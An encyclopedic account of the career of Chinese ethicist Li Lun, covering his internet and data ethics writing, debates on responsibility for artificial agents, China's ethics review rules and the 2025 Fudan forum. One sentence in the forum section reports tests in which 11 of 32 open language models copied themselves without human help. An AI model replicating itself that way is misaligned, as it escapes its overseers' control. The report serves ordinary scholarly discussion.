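# Li Lun (李伦): The Career of a Chinese Ethicist of Technology and AI

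## Hunan Normal University and internet ethics, to the move to Dalian

Li Lun (李伦, born 1965) is a Chinese philosopher who works on the ethics of science and technology. He earned his doctorate at Hunan Normal University in Changsha and was a professor at its Institute of Ethics. He later moved to Dalian University of Technology, which lists him as dean of its School of Humanities and director of its centres for technology ethics and for the study of big data and AI. His early writing was about the internet and covered spam, viruses, copyright and online love affairs. Other scholars share his name, including a seismologist at Sun Yat-sen University.

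Li's field is science and technology ethics (科技伦理). The news site Huanqiu, in *科技伦理为何如此重要* (Why science and technology ethics matters so much), defines it as the values and rules of conduct that people should follow when doing research and when developing and using technology. The rules concern how people treat one another, society and nature. This definition is wide enough to cover faked laboratory data, gene editing and phone users' privacy. In China, the term is used in government policy as well as in scholarship.

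Most academics in the field come from ethics or the philosophy of science and technology, which in China also goes by an older Marxist name, the dialectics of nature. The field was small when Li entered it. Wang Shuo (2026), in *科技伦理研究的身份困境分析* (The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research), dates its boom to 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui caused a scandal by editing the genes of babies. Wang, a doctoral student at Tsinghua University, counted more than 590 articles a year on the subject in China's leading journals from 2019 on. The journals published 1.48 times as many in the six years to 2024 as in all the years before.

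Internet ethics (网络伦理) is the study of moral problems that arise in computer networks and online life. Li and his colleagues treated it as part of science and technology ethics. Wang's count is based on a search for nine terms, including data ethics and AI ethics but not internet ethics, which is a small sign of how much the labels have changed since Li began.

### Education and posts in Hunan

Li's staff page at Dalian lists a doctorate from Hunan Normal University, but no year, subject or supervisor. The English version of the page lists the same degree and a 2019 paper on the autonomy and responsibility of AI systems, so the Hunan graduate and the later writer on AI are the same person. Li had the doctorate by January 2005, when a printed author note described him as a doctor of philosophy, born in 1965, from Shaoyang in Hunan, and a professor at the Institute of Ethics, then part of the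 university's School of Public Administration.

He had been at the institute for some years by then; he gave it as his affiliation in an article in 2000. The date of his promotion to professor is unknown.

The January 2005 note appeared in 《伦理学研究》 (*Studies in Ethics*), whose editor-in-chief, Tang Kailin, was also the institute's director. Li published there at least twice that year. His author notes list the professorship but no editorial post, and nothing else confirms that he held one. Li may also have written two books on internet ethics during his Hunan years, 《鼠标下的德性》 (roughly, *Virtue under the Mouse*) and 《网络传播伦理》 (*The Ethics of Network Communication*), but their authorship and dates are unconfirmed.

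### The network as an environment

The 2000 article is Li's fullest early statement on the internet. Li wrote it with Tang Yizhi, who worked in the computer department of Hunan University, also in Changsha. *“网络生态危机”与网络生态伦理初探* (roughly, A first look at the "network ecological crisis" and network ecological ethics) starts from the idea that the network has become a "second living environment" for human beings. Tang and Li reason that people can therefore pollute it, and that its condition affects the quality of their lives as the condition of air and water does.

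Tang and Li describe five kinds of damage. Spam, rumour and pornography pollute the information people take in. Viruses, malicious hackers and online crime make the network unsafe. Private space shrinks because every movement online leaves a trail; their examples are the serial number built into the Pentium III chip and a "back door" in Windows 98. Information piles up until nobody can find the useful part. Dominant cultures crowd out others, which they compare to a loss of species. They argue that all this is hard to contain because it spreads worldwide almost at once. The "Love Bug" virus, recent news when they wrote, had cost well over a billion dollars within days.

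Tang and Li accept immature technology and slow legislation as causes, but focus mostly on attitudes. One is the worship of information, a phrase they take from the American critic Theodore Roszak. They argue that people who revere information for its own sake produce and copy too much of it, and admire those who manipulate it, including vandals. Another is the hacker creed recorded by the journalist Steven Levy, which demands unlimited access to computers and free information. Tang and Li blame only its extreme form, in which breaking into a system becomes a proof of skill. They also think that many users confuse "virtual" with "unreal" and so excuse behavior online that they would condemn in a forest or a river.

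The last cause they give is a dilemma about supervision. An unsupervised network is easily abused, but heavy supervision destroys the openness that makes it a network. National rules don't resolve this, because material that is legal in one country is visible in all the others.

The remedy includes better technology, more money and bandwidth, new laws, and cooperation between states. Tang and Li add an ethics with five principles, drawing on environmental ethics and bioethics.

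- Do no harm. An act online must not injure other users or the network itself. This is the minimum, and viruses and online crime fail it.
- Justice. Users owe something to each other and to later generations, who should inherit a clean network. The principle also covers the gap between people who control information and people who lack it.
- Respect. The person at the other end is not a string of digits to copy and paste, and has a right to control private information.
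- Permission. Where people share no common morality, authority over another person can come only from that person's consent. The idea is that of the American bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt. Entering someone's system without leave breaks it.
- Sustainable development. Whatever people do online must leave the network able to go on growing in good health.

The weakness in Tang and Li's argument is that they do not rank their principles. A hacker might enter a hospital's system uninvited, damage nothing and report a hole that criminals could have used. This passes the test of harm and arguably serves the health of the network, but it violates the principle of permission. The intrusion is wrong on their account, but they do not explain why consent should outweigh the benefit. They also leave the dilemma about supervision unresolved, because a censor and a libertarian could both claim to be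 protecting the network's "balance", and the article gives no way to measure it.

The remarks on privacy have lasted better. Tang and Li call personal information a new currency of the digital economy and ask whether offering a free service gives a company unlimited rights over its users. They compare such companies to paternalist doctors who decide for their patients. This was a side point under the principle of respect in 2000, but it is close to the central question of what scholars now call data ethics.

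### Love online, and an argument for sorting problems

Five years later Li took up a much narrower subject with Chen Tao, a master's student at the same school. In *Cyberlove and its Ethical Issues*, Li and Chen (2005) propose that the Chinese word for online romance (网恋) covers two things. "Cyberlove I" is love conducted through the internet, and "Cyberlove II" is "pure" cyberlove, which exists only online.

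The film *You've Got Mail* illustrates the difference. Joe and Kathleen are rival booksellers who confide in each other by email, neither knowing who the other is, and eventually agree to meet. This is Cyberlove I, because they court over the network, as people once did by letter, and the relationship is headed for ordinary life. If they had agreed never to meet but still regarded each other as a couple, it would have been Cyberlove II. Chen Po-cheng (2022) uses the same film in *來自雲端的你* (You, from the cloud), a counselling handout for university students in Taiwan, and divides online romance in nearly the same way. The handout also includes a borderline case, in which two people meet online but fall in love only after meeting in person. It is debatable whether this is love through the internet or only an introduction through it.

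Li and Chen, who list internet addiction among their keywords, also divide the ethical problems into three types. In their abstract they call these simply Problem I, Problem II and Problem III, but the purpose of the division is clear: different kinds of problems need different responses, and a general verdict for or against online romance would miss this.

A few cases show how such sorting can help, though they may not match Li and Chen's own three types. In the film, Joe discovers Kathleen's identity first and hides it from her. This is deceit, as it would be in paper letters, so ordinary rules of honesty apply. Those rules do not settle whether a married man is unfaithful if he has an online partner he never intends to meet, because the dispute is over what marriage vows cover when a relationship has no physical side. A student who gives up sleep and classes to stay online with a partner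 has a different problem, which might persist if a game replaced the partner, so the student needs help with a habit rather than a lecture on fidelity.

The underlying question is whether the network creates new moral problems or only carries old ones. Tang and Li did not ask this in their 2000 article. They treated fraud, rumour and viruses alike as damage to one environment, and proposed a single set of principles to remedy them all.

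### Free software and the 2005 conference

While at the institute, Li also published a book chapter on ownership, *“数字困境”与网络知识产权伦理原则* (The "digital dilemma" and ethical principles for intellectual property online), with the People's Publishing House. Li returned to the subject in September 2005 in a talk on free software, meaning programs that anyone may study, change and pass on. He asked how such an idealistic movement could arise while science itself was becoming commercial, and answered that programmers were trying to revive in software the older ethos of science, in which researchers share what they find. The movement had in turn encouraged "open science", which resists secrecy in research and strong intellectual property claims. The talk presented a disciplined form of the belief in free information as a model for science, whereas in 2000 Li and Tang had listed that belief, when carried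 to extremes, among the causes of damage.

The occasion was a national conference on frontier problems in science and technology ethics, held in Zhangjiajie, Hunan, from 24 to 27 September. The Institute of Ethics organised it with 《伦理学研究》 and the publisher of the journal *Social Sciences in China*. It drew 41 participants and 31 papers, on topics from cloning and organ transplants to nanotechnology. One speaker, Liu Zeyuan, came from Dalian University of Technology, Li's later employer. Another, Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a cyber ethics built on "information ecology", so Tang and Li were not the only ones to describe the network in environmental terms.

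In his report on the conference, *中国科技伦理研究范式回归的契机* (roughly, An opportunity for Chinese science and technology ethics to return to its paradigm), Li argued that ethicists, philosophers of science and technology, and scientists should study the problems together, and should combine case studies and facts with philosophical argument. He thought Chinese scholars had neglected both. Ethicists and scientists had no dealings, and even ethicists and philosophers of technology seldom talked. Scientists therefore dismissed the field's work as scratching an itch through a boot, while philosophers found it shallow.

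"Return" is an odd word for this, because Li names no earlier period in which Chinese scholars had worked that way. He calls cooperation an inner requirement of the subject, so the return is to what the field ought to be by its nature.

The talks on human cloning give an idea of what Li hoped for. Chen Dayuan, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, opposed human cloning because of its effects on society and on kinship and inheritance law, and wanted legislation that would still allow animal cloning. Xu Zongliang, a professor at Fudan University, also opposed it but rejected any argument from consequences, holding that cloning a person violates human dignity whatever good might come of it. Both supported a ban, but they would disagree if the social harms turned out to be avoidable. This difference might never have emerged at a meeting of only scientists or only philosophers.

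One conference is weak evidence of a turn in the whole field. Li names only two participants, Chen and the geneticist Zhang Sizhong, as representatives of the scientists, and he acknowledges that the attempt may be immature.

Part of Li's hope had come true by the time of Wang's paper, two decades later. Wang writes that ethicists and philosophers of science and technology used to have little contact and have begun to merge as the subject has grown fashionable; eleven learned societies jointly hosted a national forum on it in 2024. The complaint about method still applies. Wang finds that most research remains abstract and normative and gives little guidance to the people who have to govern technology. Wang proposes a more empirical remedy than Li did: surveys, case studies, analysis of social media and simulation. Li had worried equally about losing philosophical depth, which concerns Wang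 much less.

Wang also says that scholars no longer agree on what the term covers, a difficulty Li did not raise in 2005. In Wang's account, it first meant the professional rules of researchers, then the risks of particular technologies, and now the ethics of a whole society that runs on technology. This order is a little too neat, because in 2000 Tang and Li were already writing about the network as a place where everyone lives, which fits Wang's latest and broadest meaning.

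Wang thinks it is neither necessary nor feasible to make the field a discipline of its own, and points to an earlier Chinese attempt to establish science and technology studies as an independent discipline. That attempt failed because of unclear boundaries and problems with resources, evaluation and training. Wang would rather keep the field open and shared by many disciplines. This resembles the mixed group Li praised at Zhangjiajie, although Li described the subject as a branch of applied ethics, which Wang finds too narrow.

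Wang adds that scholars abroad rarely use the term "science and technology ethics". Their nearest equivalents are "responsible research and innovation", which Wang traces to the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, and ELSI, the study of the ethical, legal and social issues that a new technology raises. ELSI began with the Human Genome Project in the United States. Li adopted the label for the centre on big data and AI after the move to Dalian.

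## The move to Dalian and the turn to data and AI ethics

Li moved from Changsha to Dalian, a port city in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, some time between September 2005, when he was still at the institute in Hunan, and March 2022, when he began leading a Liaoning provincial project. His Dalian university's record of the project lists colleagues from the university on his team. His staff page there includes articles from 2018 and 2019, but the university added at least one of them in June 2022, so they do not show that he was in Dalian when he wrote them.

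It is also unknown when Li became dean of the School of Humanities, took charge of the research centres, or gave up either role. The latest firm date for any of his posts is January 2025, when an author note listed him as a professor in Dalian's philosophy department. The note accompanies *超越“反向适应”* (Beyond "Reverse Adaptation"), an article on algorithms by Li and Liu Mengdi (2025), a doctoral student in the same department. Chinese author notes often leave out administrative posts, so he may still have been dean at the time.

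### Two centres and two committees

The centre for science and technology ethics and management has the wider remit, covering ethics, the management of research, and science policy. It is both a provincial research base and a provincial think tank. Dalian University of Technology uses it to build up science and technology ethics under "Double First-Class", a national programme that supports selected universities and disciplines. The other centre studies the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) of big data and AI. Wang Xianwen was Li's deputy there.

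An ELSI researcher could study a metro operator's plan to replace tickets with face recognition. The legal questions include how long the operator may keep the images and whether the police may see them. A lawful system could still be unfair to passengers who have no other way to get to work, and whose consent therefore means little. The social questions include what happens to people whom the cameras repeatedly misidentify. The Human Genome Project's funders paid for studies of this kind out of the research budget, so researchers raised such questions while the science was still under way. It is unclear whether the Dalian centre had any comparable tie to engineers.

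The centre was also the lead institution (主任单位) of the science and technology ethics committee of the Chinese Society for Ethics. It held the same position on the science, technology and engineering ethics committee of the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature, the national society for the philosophy and social study of science and technology. Li had complained in 2005 of a divide between ethicists and philosophers of technology, and his centre now had a leading role on both sides.

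A lead institution is responsible for running a committee and often supplies its chair, but the title belongs to the institution. Li may have chaired one or both committees, though this is unconfirmed. Both belong to learned societies and have no regulatory power. They are separate from the AI ethics committee that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up in 2019. Chen Xiaoping chairs that committee, according to Hou Naizhen's *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (The state of AI ethics research in China), a survey published in Japan in 2022.

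### From the worship of information to data ethics

Hou dates the growth of Chinese AI ethics to July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for a new generation of AI. The plan uses the word "ethics" about 15 times and treats ethical norms as one of the safeguards for the technology's development. In these years, Li himself first wrote about data.

Data ethics (数据伦理) is the study of moral problems in collecting, sharing and using data. Li (2018) challenged "dataism" in *“楚门效应”:数据巨机器的“意识形态”* (The "Truman effect": the "ideology" of the data megamachine). Dataism, popularised by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, is the idea that the world consists of flows of data and that a thing is worth what it contributes to processing them. The American critic Lewis Mumford used "megamachine" to mean a society organised like one enormous machine, with people as its parts. "Truman"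 refers to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who has lived since birth in a television studio and takes it for the real world.

Li opposed dataism with a data ethics based on rights. The following year, he and Huang Guan argued for a "humanist" data ethics against dataism in 《伦理学研究》, the Hunan journal where he had published in 2005.

Dataism extends the worship of information that Tang and Li had criticised in 2000. The hackers they wrote about wanted information to be free so that people could use it, while in Harari's account the free flow of data is a good in itself.

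If a company wanted a hospital's old scans to train a program that detects tumours, a dataist would consider it a waste to lock the scans away, because they are worth most when they circulate. In a rights-based ethics, the starting point is the patients' claim over their records, which does not weaken when the records become valuable. Tang and Li's principle of permission would have led to the same conclusion.

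A humanist ethics is harder to apply here. If it means putting human welfare first, it could favour handing over the scans, because the program might save lives, and so conflict with the rights-based view. If it means respect for each person, the two views largely agree. Li used both labels within about a year, so the difference matters to anyone drawing a rule from his work.

### Grants

Only one grant from the National Social Science Fund (国家社科基金), China's main state funder of research in the humanities and social sciences, has a confirmed link to Li, and it also concerns data. Li and Liu credit this grant, major project 17ZDA023, which covers ethical constraints on developing the value of information in a big data environment. Its number dates the award to 2017.

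The project's leader is unconfirmed. Wang Shuqing, then a lecturer at Hunan Normal University, credits the same grant in *人工智能体“有意不为”的伦理意蕴* (Ethical Implications of Artificial Agents' "Intending Not to Do", 2020), so the money supported work in Changsha as well as Dalian. This may reflect a partnership between Li's old university and his new one, but the acknowledgement shows only that Wang drew on the grant.

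Dalian's record of another of its grants from the fund, 22BZX025, lists Li's colleague Yu Xue as leader and does not include Li on the team. The grant is easy to credit to Li by mistake because it concerns the ethics governance of AI.

### A book series launched in Haikou

Li was editor-in-chief of a book series on the ethics of the internet, big data and AI. Its publisher, Science Press, launched the series in Haikou, the capital of Hainan province, at an event organised with the Society for Dialectics of Nature's committee on science, technology and engineering ethics. This was one of the two committees that Li's centre led. The date of the launch is unknown, but it was probably after July 2017, because one speaker, the society's chair He Minghong, said that AI had become part of national strategy.

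According to Dalian University of Technology's *Internet、Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Release Conference*, Wang Hansong, the university's Party secretary, headed the series' editorial board. The eight consultants included three members of China's national academies of science and engineering, an official of the Chinese Society of Automation, and the president of the Chinese Society for Ethics. These appointments show that the university and the learned societies backed the series, but they give little indication of who did the editing.

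Some of the people who took part in Li's new work on data and AI were contacts from his Hunan years. Tang Kailin, who directed the Institute of Ethics when Li worked there, was a consultant, as was Liu Zeyuan, the Dalian scholar who had spoken at Zhangjiajie in 2005. The English notice lists a speaker from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as "Wei Weiwen", probably a slip for Duan Weiwen, who had also been at Zhangjiajie.

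Li told the audience that the series would include both essay collections and monographs, and would give researchers from different disciplines somewhere to publish on these problems. He also wanted it to offer practical answers for governance. The university's launch notice called it the first comprehensive academic series of its kind, a claim that warrants some caution. Two collections, 《人工智能与大数据伦理》 (*The Ethics of AI and Big Data*) and 《数据伦理与算法伦理》 (*Data Ethics and Algorithm Ethics*), may belong to the series, but this is unconfirmed.

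The series put the internet, big data and AI under one heading. This makes sense for privacy, which is an issue in all three, but works less well for the question of who is to blame when a machine does harm that nobody intended. The early internet papers did not need to cover that question.

### Who answers for an artificial agent?

*人工智能体的自主性与责任承担* (roughly, *The autonomy of artificial agents and the bearing of responsibility*) appeared in 《自然辩证法通讯》 (*Journal of Dialectics of Nature*) in 2019. Dalian's record of the article names Song Chunyan as first author and Li as corresponding author, the person who deals with the journal and with readers' questions. Authorship is worth checking because Li's staff page also lists *The relationship between body donation and attitudes toward death and altruism*, a paper in an anatomy journal that may well be by someone else with the same name.

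Artificial agents (人工智能体) are AI systems that act with varying degrees of independence from their makers and users, such as driverless cars and robots that look after elderly people. Wang Shuqing considers an agent that can deliberately refrain from doing something wrong, which is more demanding than simply failing to act.

Autonomy makes it hard to assign blame, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what they control and can foresee, as when a driver crashes an ordinary car. But an artificial agent makes some of its own choices, and if it learns from experience, even its designers may be unable to predict them. The more the system decides, the weaker the grounds for blaming any particular human. Yet the system cannot pay damages or feel remorse, and punishing it would achieve nothing.

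This is new compared with Li's work from 2000. The "Love Bug" virus also spread by itself, but it did what its author had written it to do, so it was clear who was to blame.

Consider a driverless taxi that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a tree. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu, whose "Confucian robotic ethics" Hou discusses at length, would have the car keep to its role of protecting its passengers. Suppose it does so and the pedestrian dies. The passenger was reading a newspaper, the taxi company had followed every instruction in the manual, and the engineers had not anticipated this particular street.

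Chinese philosophers disagree about such cases, and Song and Li's position is unconfirmed. In a 2017 article that Hou summarises, Duan argues that AI only imitates a subject because it has no will or self-awareness and behaves as people designed it to. He divides responsibility between those who design a system and those who control it. Applied to the taxi, this makes the engineers responsible for the rule that puts passengers first, even though they did not foresee the situation on the street. The company would be responsible if it had sent the car out with a faulty brake.

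Duan's division works well when someone chose the rule, but less well when the taxi learned a behavior from millions of journeys. One reply is that the designers chose to let it learn and should answer for that risk. This is a reasonable basis for compensation, but a weaker one for moral blame if they tested the car as carefully as anyone could.

Wu Tongli, another philosopher in Hou's survey, takes the opposite view. Wu holds that an AI that can judge a situation for itself and adapt its rules has real autonomy, and that people should recognise it as a moral subject. Liu Yong'an rejects this, arguing that present AI has no conscious experience and so cannot introspect or empathise. They disagree about whether responsibility depends on how a system behaves or on whether it has conscious experience.

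Others try to spread responsibility more widely. *试论人工智能的伦理责任* (On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence, 2020), an article from Shanghai University's philosophy department, finds serious difficulties with treating machines as slaves and with making them moral subjects. It proposes an extended subject that includes both people and machines, so that responsibility falls on every party connected with the machine. This idea suited official policy, as a national expert committee had listed shared responsibility among its eight principles for AI in June 2019.

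Wang Le (2024), in *人工智能体的负责困境及其关系式出路新解* (New Interpretation of the Responsibility Dilemma of Artificial Intelligence Agent and Its Relationship Solution), points out that when a group acts together and divides the responsibility, it matters a great deal whether each member can bear a part. By the usual standards, a machine cannot. If the taxi is a quarter to blame, no one bears that quarter, and the responsibility gap returns. Wang Le considers a "relational" solution, in which the people affected by a system may treat it as something close to a responsible party because of how it behaves towards them. But the pedestrian's family may not want to treat the taxi that way, and it is hard to see what they would gain by it.

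The main objection to giving machines any responsibility is political. *人工智能体能否成为道德主体?* (Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject, 2026) draws on Marx's philosophy of practice to argue that moral agency grows out of the work by which human beings change the world and themselves. On this view, AI is a tool that this work has produced, and blaming it hides the people who have power over it, such as those who run a driverless taxi company.

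This objection does not depend on the Marxist account of where morality comes from, only on the simpler point that companies have an interest in moving blame elsewhere. But it leaves open which human should be held responsible when everyone involved took proper care. A law that makes the operator pay in every case would compensate the family without finding anyone guilty, and might be the best available answer.

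### Adapting to the algorithm

By 2025 Li had turned to systems that do harm without any accident. Li and Liu argue that algorithms now give people detailed, convenient advice tailored to each user, and that people then begin to adapt themselves to the algorithm. They call this "reverse adaptation", a phrase that goes back to the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who used it for the way people adjust their ends to suit the means they have.

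In their account, the algorithm first obscures what people originally wanted. It also stifles new culture and leaves people in a fragmented reality where they no longer notice that they have changed. They come to accept this willingly and end up unable to connect with one another. For example, a person who lets an app choose every song may stop looking for music, come to like what the app is good at supplying, and have less to talk about with friends whose apps supply something else. As a remedy, Li and Liu propose an attitude of reflecting on this adaptation and going beyond it, towards a good life of "harmonious resonance".

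Some of these ideas, including the fear for cultural variety, come directly from the 2000 article, but the role of consent has changed. Reverse adaptation happens to people who agreed to everything, so Tang and Li's principle of permission does not protect them from it.

It also makes the harm hard to identify. People have always adapted to their tools, and someone who learned to live by the clock did not obviously lose an original will. Li and Liu need a way to distinguish tastes that an algorithm has distorted from tastes it has helped a person discover. They cannot rely on whether the person is satisfied, because on their account the victims are content. Their claim that algorithms leave people unable to connect is easier to test. Researchers could compare the friendships of heavy and light users over several years, or ask some users to switch off recommendations and see what changes.

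## Ethics governance work since 2022 and the present post

On 20 March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology (《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》). Ethics governance (伦理治理) means the committees, reviews, rules and training by which institutions put ethical principles into practice. Chinese hospitals already had ethics committees for medical research. The Opinions extended such governance to science and technology in general, including AI, and made local governments responsible for it in their own areas.

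An editors' note in *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* from November 2022 lists four meetings that branches of the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature held in response to the Opinions. The first, on ethics teaching, took place only eleven days after the Opinions came out. The committee led by Li's centre in Dalian is not among the organisers, but the editors list only the meetings from which they chose papers.

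### The national rules

Sun Chunchen, president of the Chinese Society for Ethics, wrote the Huanqiu article that defines science and technology ethics. Sun also argues there that governance needs philosophers, because officials cannot draft reasonable norms or supervise research effectively unless someone has worked out the ethical case for the norms, and the public will otherwise distrust the research. One of Sun's examples is whether a major new project should follow a principle of precaution, holding back until the risks are clear, or a principle of getting there first.

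Sun leaves that question open, and an ethics committee is badly placed to answer it. A ministry or company has usually decided that the race is worth running before a university's committee receives a proposal. The committee can demand a better consent form or a smaller trial, but it has little influence over the direction of a field.

The main rules for these committees are the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》), which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in September 2023 and which took effect on 1 December. An institution working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including scientists in the relevant field, experts in ethics and law, and people from outside the institution.

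Some research needs a second review, in which local or sectoral authorities arrange for outside experts to check the decision of the institution's own committee. This research includes clinical studies that implant brain-computer interfaces to treat neurological or psychiatric illness, algorithms able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes, and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. A driverless taxi could fall into the last group, so regulators now have a procedure for examining the kind of artificial agent that Song and Li wrote about in 2019. The procedure applies before anything goes wrong and does not settle who is to blame if something does.

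AI now also has its own review rules, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released in draft in August 2025. The date they took effect is unconfirmed.

### The Liaoning study

Li's only confirmed governance work for a public authority is a study of his own province, 辽宁省科技伦理治理现状与对策研究 (roughly, The state of science and technology ethics governance in Liaoning, and what to do about it). The Liaoning Provincial Science and Technology Department funded it under grant 2022JH4/10100077, and Li led the ten other members of the team.

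Dalian lists the project as starting on 1 March 2022, nearly three weeks before the Opinions appeared. The department approved the study only on 2 August, so the starting date may be a formality and the study a response to the new national policy. The team was due to finish on 1 March 2023 but finished on 30 November, nine months late. By then the review measures were public, and they came into force the next day. Any advice the team gave on committees was therefore timely, but nobody in the province yet had experience of working under the measures.

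The team included Wang Xianwen, Li's deputy at the centre on big data and AI, and Yu Xue, an associate professor in the School of Humanities who works on ethics and the philosophy of science and technology. The others were Li Lei, Yan Ping, Wang Zhiqi, Wang Wenjing, Li Yingjie, Guo Jing, Chen Gaohua and Wang Qian.

The study's findings are unknown, as is any effect on provincial policy. Its title sets two tasks, to describe the governance that Liaoning had and to recommend improvements. The first is harder than it may look. Counting committees would not be enough, because a province could have one in every university and hospital without any of them ever rejecting a project. A researcher would also want to know how many proposals the committees changed or refused, who sat on them, and which institutions had none. A hospital testing a program that reads scans probably has a committee already,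 while the small company that wrote the program may never have needed one. If the team did collect such evidence, the study is the kind of empirical work that Wang Shuo, the Tsinghua student, found lacking in the field.

### An attitude or a rule

Li's only known publication on AI since the study ended is the article on "reverse adaptation", written with Liu Mengdi. The East China Normal University journal published it in January 2025 in a section on restarting the dialogue between technology and the humanities. No interview or talk confirmed to be his from these years sets out his proposals for governing AI.

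Li and Liu recommend what they call an ethical attitude towards algorithms to protect the "essential existence" of human beings, because people who fit themselves to algorithms forget how they ought to live. They propose no committee, audit or law in their abstract, which is a little surprising because Li had recently led a study of governance for a provincial government.

The harm Li and Liu describe may explain it. Suppose a company's ethics committee reviews a video app. The app protects users' data, nobody gets hurt, and all its users have agreed to the terms. The committee has no obvious reason to object, because the change that worries Li and Liu would take years and show up only across a large population. The second review for algorithms that steer social attitudes comes closer to covering this harm, but a gradual narrowing of taste is much harder to detect than a campaign to stir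 up the public.

An attitude is also limited as a remedy, because people who have not noticed that they have adapted have little reason to reflect on it. Rules can help by giving people a chance to choose. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to let users switch off personalised recommendations. But this option helps only people who want something other than what the algorithm supplies, so the rule still depends on people having the attitude.

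### The 2025 forum in Shanghai

Li is next recorded at the Third China Forum on Ethics of Science and Technology, held at Fudan University on 21 and 22 November 2025. The forum, on ethics in the era of AI, drew more than a hundred scholars and nearly 300 graduate students, according to Fudan University's *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* (2025). Its host, a national society for science and technology ethics, was still being set up, as it had been at the previous forum a year earlier. Wang Jinzhan of the China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella body for scientists' societies, urged the society's supporters to speed up the preparations. Once established, the society will overlap with the two committees that Li's Dalian centre led.

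On the closing day, Li moderated the keynote session and was one of six scholars who summed up the previous day's smaller sessions. Fudan University's *Closing Ceremony of the Third China Science and Technology Ethics Forum* (2025) does not report what he said or which session he summarised, so the talks are evidence of the debate he took part in but not of his own views.

Two of the four speakers he introduced thought that informed consent, the usual safeguard in medicine, no longer works well enough. Zhai Xiaomei of Peking Union Medical College raised this problem with medical AI, along with the difficulty of keeping health data private. Zhou Cheng of Peking University raised it with brain implants, which patients may depend on for many years and which could expose their thoughts or alter their sense of who they are. Because patients who sign a form before surgery cannot know how these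 effects will feel later, Zhou proposed consent in stages, with special disclosures, independent advisers and long-term follow-up. His proposal keeps something like Tang and Li's principle of permission, but has doctors ask again as circumstances change.

Gu Tianlong of Jinan University wanted engineers to build ethical requirements into systems that generate text and images, for example by reducing bias, protecting privacy and recording where data came from. This would make some rules easier to enforce. But a record of where data came from helps investigators work out what happened, not who should pay for the damage.

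The fourth speaker, Wang Jinlin of Fudan, wanted ethics governance to cover the energy that AI uses. Wang proposed "entropy efficiency", the social and economic value that a system produces for each unit of energy it consumes. The energy is easy to measure, but the value is harder because a reviewer comparing two systems would first have to decide how much an hour of entertainment is worth relative to a faster diagnosis.

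On the opening day, several speakers had held people responsible for AI. Wang Shuqin of Capital Normal University argued that because intelligent agents embody human intentions, humans are responsible for aligning them with human values. Gong Qun of Renmin University called for governance centred on human responsibility and backed by audits of algorithms. This is close to Duan Weiwen's position and has the same difficulty accounting for behavior that a machine has learned and nobody intended. Yang Min of Fudan gave a reason to take that difficulty seriously, reporting that 11 of 32 openly available language models had copied themselves without human help in tests.

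Zheng Qinghua of Tongji University came closest to disagreeing directly with Li. Zheng said that alignment has to be mutual, with developers using human feedback to train AI in human values and people adapting to new ways of working with it. Li and Liu regard much of this human adaptation as the danger. The two positions are compatible if people choose which habits to change and can change them back, as when a doctor learns to check a program's diagnosis. They conflict if the doctor slowly loses the ability to diagnose patients alone and does not notice.

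Fudan's president, Jin Li, also presented "Yi Jian", which Jin called the world's first AI agent system designed specifically for ethics review. Such a tool could help a committee with too many applications and too few experts. It could also introduce the responsibility gap into the review. If the system recommends approving a dangerous project and busy committee members sign off on its advice, they remain formally responsible for a judgement they barely made.

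### Dalian or Hunan

A Fudan University notice dated 1 December 2025 introduces Li as a professor at Hunan Normal University and director of its Institute for AI Moral Decision-Making. It is the only record that places him in Hunan at this time. The notice does not give his name in Chinese characters, but the field and university fit the ethicist, who had studied and taught there, and the institute's name fits his work on artificial agents. The institute's founding date, staff and research programme are unknown.

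The evidence for Dalian is older or undated. The latest dated statement of his post there is the January 2025 author note to Li and Liu's article, which the journal had accepted the month before. His Dalian staff page, which lists him as a professor in the School of Humanities, gained an entry on 19 February 2025, but this is weaker evidence than the author note because a university can add publications to a page without the professor's involvement. An undated Dalian University of Technology page that lists him as dean and centre director was still online in November 2025, but universities often leave such pages up after people leave.

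Li most likely moved back to Changsha between early 2025 and November of that year. Fudan's notice links him to Hunan twice, the second time with a specific title, so a mistake is unlikely. He could instead hold posts at both universities, which is fairly common among senior Chinese academics. In late 2024, for instance, Sun Chunchen was both president of the Chinese Society for Ethics and a specially appointed professor at Hunan Normal's institute of moral culture. A second post of this kind would let Li direct an institute in Changsha without leaving Dalian.

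No notice of Li's appointment in Hunan or departure from Dalian has been found, and the forum was a year ago. Hunan Normal University is therefore his last known affiliation, and it is unconfirmed whether he still holds his posts in Dalian.
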